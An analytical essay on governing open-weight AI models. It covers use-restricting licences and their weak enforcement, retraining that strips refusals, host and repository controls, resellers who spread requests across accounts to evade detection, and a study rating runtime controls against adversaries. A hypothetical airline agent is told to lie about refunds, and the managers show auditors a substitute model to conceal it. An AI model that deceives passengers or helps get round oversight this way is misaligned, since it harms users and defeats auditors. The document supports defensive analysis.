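Model licences that restrict use go back to the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which combine free access with a list of prohibited uses. BigScience, an international research group, released its language model BLOOM under one in 2022, and the image generator Stable Diffusion appeared under another that year. Anyone who passes on such a model, or a version they have retrained, must impose the same restrictions on the recipient. Most programmers would not call these open-source licences, because the standard definition of open source rules out limits on how people use the software.

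Other organisations have adapted the idea to their own concerns. SIL International based a licence for language models that represent indigenous languages on the Open RAIL-M family, the version for freely shared models. It wanted to encourage the release of these models while protecting the communities that speak the languages from harmful uses. Meta wrote its own list of prohibited uses for Llama 2, and Klyman reported in 2024 that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used the Llama 2 licence.

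The Stable Diffusion licence also reserved the developer's right to restrict misuse remotely. A developer can do this on its own servers, but it cannot reach a copy on a laptop that isn't connected to those servers.

### Whether anyone has enforced these restrictions

There is no clear public case of a court enforcing a use restriction in an open-weight model's licence, and no well-documented case of a repository removing a model because the developer complained about a prohibited use.

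The nearest legal precedent is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a case about model railway software. A US appeals court held that a copyright owner could enforce the conditions of an open-source licence, which required users to give credit and describe their changes. A developer could try the same argument against someone who used its model for fraud, but it would first have to show that copyright protects the weights. Whether it does is unsettled, because an algorithm sets the weights' values during training and US copyright law requires a human author. If copyright doesn't apply, the developer has to rely on contract law, and someone who got the weights from a friend may never have agreed to a contract. KIberblick also found that Ergo's licence doesn't specify which country's law applies or which courts would hear a dispute.

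Takedowns have happened for other reasons. In 2023, GitHub removed a tool for downloading leaked copies of the first Llama model after Meta sent it a copyright notice. Meta was then giving the weights only to approved researchers, so it objected to unauthorised copying rather than to any particular use. Hugging Face acted on its own judgment in 2022 when it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a developer had trained on posts from an abusive internet forum.

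Even with clear legal rights, a developer would struggle to discover a breach. If a fraudster runs Ergo on a private server to write phishing emails, Amazon has no record of it, and nothing in the emails identifies the model. Even if Amazon found out, the fraudster may be anonymous or live in a country where Amazon can't easily sue. The restrictions probably influence companies that employ lawyers and have reputations to protect, but those companies were already the least likely to commit fraud.

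### What survives further training

A model refuses harmful requests because its developer trained it to, and someone with the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. Using an altered copy of Ergo with weakened safeguards breaches the licence, but according to KIberblick, such copies were on Hugging Face by the day after Ergo's release.

A refusal rate describes only the version the developer tested. Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests from three public tests, compared with about 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A high rate helps an airline that runs the model unchanged in a chatbot, since passengers can't retrain it by chatting with it, but it doesn't protect against a criminal who has retrained a copy.

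Developers can also limit what a model learns. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights in October. Missing knowledge is generally harder to restore than refusals are to remove, because someone has to collect suitable data and pay for the training. But a model that writes excellent code can probably work out some of what it was never shown, so this approach is more likely to slow attackers than to stop them.

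Controls outside the model don't depend on its training. If the airline unknowingly installs an altered copy of Ergo and the agent tries to cancel a partly flown booking, the policy engine still denies the call, and staff still have to approve a $180 refund. The altered copy would lack the original's training against writing abusive or misleading messages, so the airline would need a separate filter for those.

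When a criminal runs the model alone, the only remaining outside controls are those held by third parties. Even without knowing which model the criminal has, a bank can hold a suspicious transfer, an email service can filter phishing messages, and a software company can fix the flaw that the criminal hoped to use.

### What repositories and hosts can do

A repository can remove an altered model, label it, or make people identify themselves before they download it. It can also search for copies openly advertised as lacking safeguards. But it can't reach copies that people have already saved, and an uploader can choose a less obvious name next time. It also has to decide whether to leave some altered models up for researchers who study how safeguards fail.

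Cloud companies may be better placed to act because the largest open models are too big for ordinary computers. The smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of one type of current data-centre chip or eight of another. Many people who can legally download Ergo would therefore have to rent machines to run it, and the rental company can suspend their accounts. Cloud companies don't have this advantage with smaller models, which people can run at home.

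AWS' service terms make customers responsible for following the licences of any software they run. If AWS reasonably believes that a customer's content breaks the law or a material term of the agreement, it will notify the customer and may ask them to remove the content or disable access to it. AWS could therefore act against a customer who breached Ergo's licence on a rented server, even if Amazon's model team never found out. But AWS would need a reason to investigate, because a company that rents out a bare machine doesn't normally read the prompts customers send to their own software.

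Hosts that run the model and sell access to it see more of how it is used, but they vary in how much data they keep. KIberblick reports that AWS does not store customers' data when they use Ergo on Amazon Bedrock, which makes it harder to find misuse spread over many conversations.

A developer could use its licence to get some of that information back. Large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot to sell Kimi K3, and Moonshot could use it to require misuse monitoring. *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (中国新闻周刊, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and wanted up to 30% of their revenue from the service. The companies had not yet settled data access or usage audits. The audits were meant to calculate Moonshot's share, but the same contract could also require hosts to report serious abuse. Hosts below a revenue threshold would be exempt. 硅基流动, which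 虎嗅网 calls China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, well below that threshold.

### Resold access to hosted models

A hosting company that runs Kimi K3 on its own chips controls the model, while a reseller only forwards its customers' requests to whoever runs it and keeps the difference in price. 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* calls this distinction important but easy to overlook.

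Many resellers are legitimate, and some check their customers carefully. Illicit resellers may open accounts under false names or buy stolen keys, then sell access to people whom the provider has banned or would refuse. The provider can still filter each request, but it knows only the resellers' accounts.

Resellers can weaken checks that look for patterns in an account's requests. A provider might notice one account that requests 40 imitation bank emails. If a reseller spreads those requests across 20 accounts, each account sends only two, mixed in with other customers' harmless requests. Banning one account would inconvenience those customers more than the fraudster, whose requests would go through the other 19.

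On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. Criminals can therefore use a model even when its weights are secret, although the provider can detect some of the traffic and cut it off.

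People could also use the airline's own agent to get unofficial access to the model. Someone could write a program that sends coding questions through the support chat and sells the answers, while the airline pays for every token. The airline can prevent most of this by requiring passengers to sign in, limiting how many messages they can send, and rejecting requests unrelated to travel.

### A deployer that wants to evade the controls

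Suppose the airline's managers now want to pay fewer refunds, so they instruct the agent to tell passengers that the $180 fare is non-refundable when it isn't.

The airline controls every safeguard at the refund desk. The policy engine enforces whatever rules the managers write, and they can leave the agent's false statements out of the log. They can also show an auditor a second version of the agent that makes no false statements. Attestation could reveal the substitution only if the auditor could check the machine that serves passengers.

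With a hosted model, the provider's classifiers might detect the dishonest instruction because it is part of every prompt. If the airline ran Ergo on its own servers, Amazon and AWS would see nothing. The evidence would have to come from sources the airline doesn't control, such as passengers who saved their messages, a bank that received their complaints, or an employee who reported the scheme. A consumer regulator could also pose as a passenger and compare the agent's answer with the fare rules, a test that would work equally well with any model.

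### Ansari's assessment of twenty controls

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, published the most systematic study of these problems in September. It examines 20 mechanisms for governing models while people are using them. Ansari argues that this stage needs more attention because legal thresholds, such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations, are based on the computation used in training. A company can make a model more capable after training, for example by having it reason for longer, without crossing them.

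Ansari rated each mechanism's readiness on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. "Near-term" mechanisms need roughly two to three years of integration or expansion, and those that require research need five to ten. "Speculative" mechanisms exist only as ideas. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

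| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Token counts for each request; separate counts for reasoning and stored text; records of the region that served a request; customer identity and request tracing | Signed tool calls and agent records; reports of capability tests; records of sources cited; readable model reasoning | Access control; output filters; regional restrictions; rate limits; permissions for agents' actions; tool authorisation and isolation; off-switches |
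| Near-term | Identifying types of work from which parts of the model are active | Hardware attestation | None |
| Requires research | None | Zero-knowledge proofs; hardware certificates for each output | None |
| Speculative | Energy use for each request | None | None |

Fifteen of the 20 are in the top row, but the rating covers only whether the building blocks exist. For instance, a record of cited sources counts as deployable even if nothing in it prevents tampering.

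#### How the controls fare against an adversary

Ansari then assessed each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the deployer, the end user, and someone who retrains the model or builds software around it. Of the 240 combinations of mechanism and adversary, 154 are relevant. Ansari's ratings for those add up to 38 adequate (about a quarter), 68 partial and 48 inadequate. Ansari never rates records of cited sources as adequate.

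Ansari concludes that no mechanism is adequate against a highly capable, state-level deployer. This is plausible, because a government that runs a model on its own machines can control the staff, the logs and physical access to the hardware. Ansari also concludes that these mechanisms are ready only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. Retraining removes enforcement built into the model, but controls outside the model can persist.

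#### How much weight the ratings can bear

Ansari is the study's only author, but a second person independently rated a random sample of seven mechanisms for readiness and agreed with Ansari on five. The second rater was one step more cautious on the other two, signed tool calls and readable reasoning. Using those scores would reduce the number of deployable mechanisms from 15 to 13. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Ansari rightly warns against reading much into either figure with so few ratings. The check covered readiness, so the finding about state-level deployers depends mainly on Ansari's judgment.

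The evidence on readiness comes largely from documentation by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, AWS. Such documentation is good evidence that a feature exists but poor evidence that it works under attack. Ansari saved the documents in May, before Anthropic released its prototype for proving which model produced an answer. The study rates mechanisms as commercial providers offer them and treats models that people run on their own hardware as a gap in coverage, so its count of 15 can't be applied to a copy of Ergo on a private server. Most of these controls would exist there only if the owner installed them.

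### Restricting release or building controls elsewhere

These weaknesses are an argument for keeping some models' weights private. With private weights, a provider can change its filters the same day it discovers a new kind of misuse, but Amazon can't do that for copies of Ergo that people have already downloaded. The licence doesn't help if nobody enforces it, and Ansari's results suggest that technical controls fail against a deployer who doesn't want them.

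Some opponents of open release have broader objections. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, warned that if open models came to dominate, the result could be "full AI communism" (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). The phrase suggests he was at least as worried about ownership and investment as about misuse, and OpenAI has an obvious interest because it sells closed models. Kimi K3 also set off an argument over whether the US should ban Chinese open models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). A ban would mostly affect American companies that obey it, because criminals and anyone abroad could keep using their copies.

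Supporters of open release argue that it gives customers more control. Amazon (2026) says customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. An airline that did so could keep passengers' conversations in-house, and its support desk would keep working if a provider withdrew the model. Ansari also cites research by Gomes, who found that restricting access to open models without also governing the hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. The criminals who buy resold access to closed models are an example of this.

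The National Cyber Security Centre's findings also support investing in defences. The Centre said the attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. If so, fixing known weaknesses would protect an airline against open models, resold closed models and human attackers.

Whether outside controls are enough depends on whether a harmful act has to pass a checkpoint that someone else runs. A fraudulent refund has to go through a payment system, and an intruder has to find a flaw that the target hasn't fixed. Open release with better defences is reasonable for models whose worst likely uses are of this kind. It is a much worse choice for a model that could substantially help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, because there may be no later chance to stop the harm. A developer should keep such a model's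 weights private unless it can remove the ability in a way that survives retraining.

The provider has to find out which kind of model it has before publishing the weights. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities before it released Large 4. During testing, Mistral offered the model only through its own service, so it could still have changed the safeguards or cancelled the release. Three weeks is a short time to look for rare but catastrophic uses. Mistral also kept training the model throughout, so the version it published on October 29 was not exactly the one testers first received.
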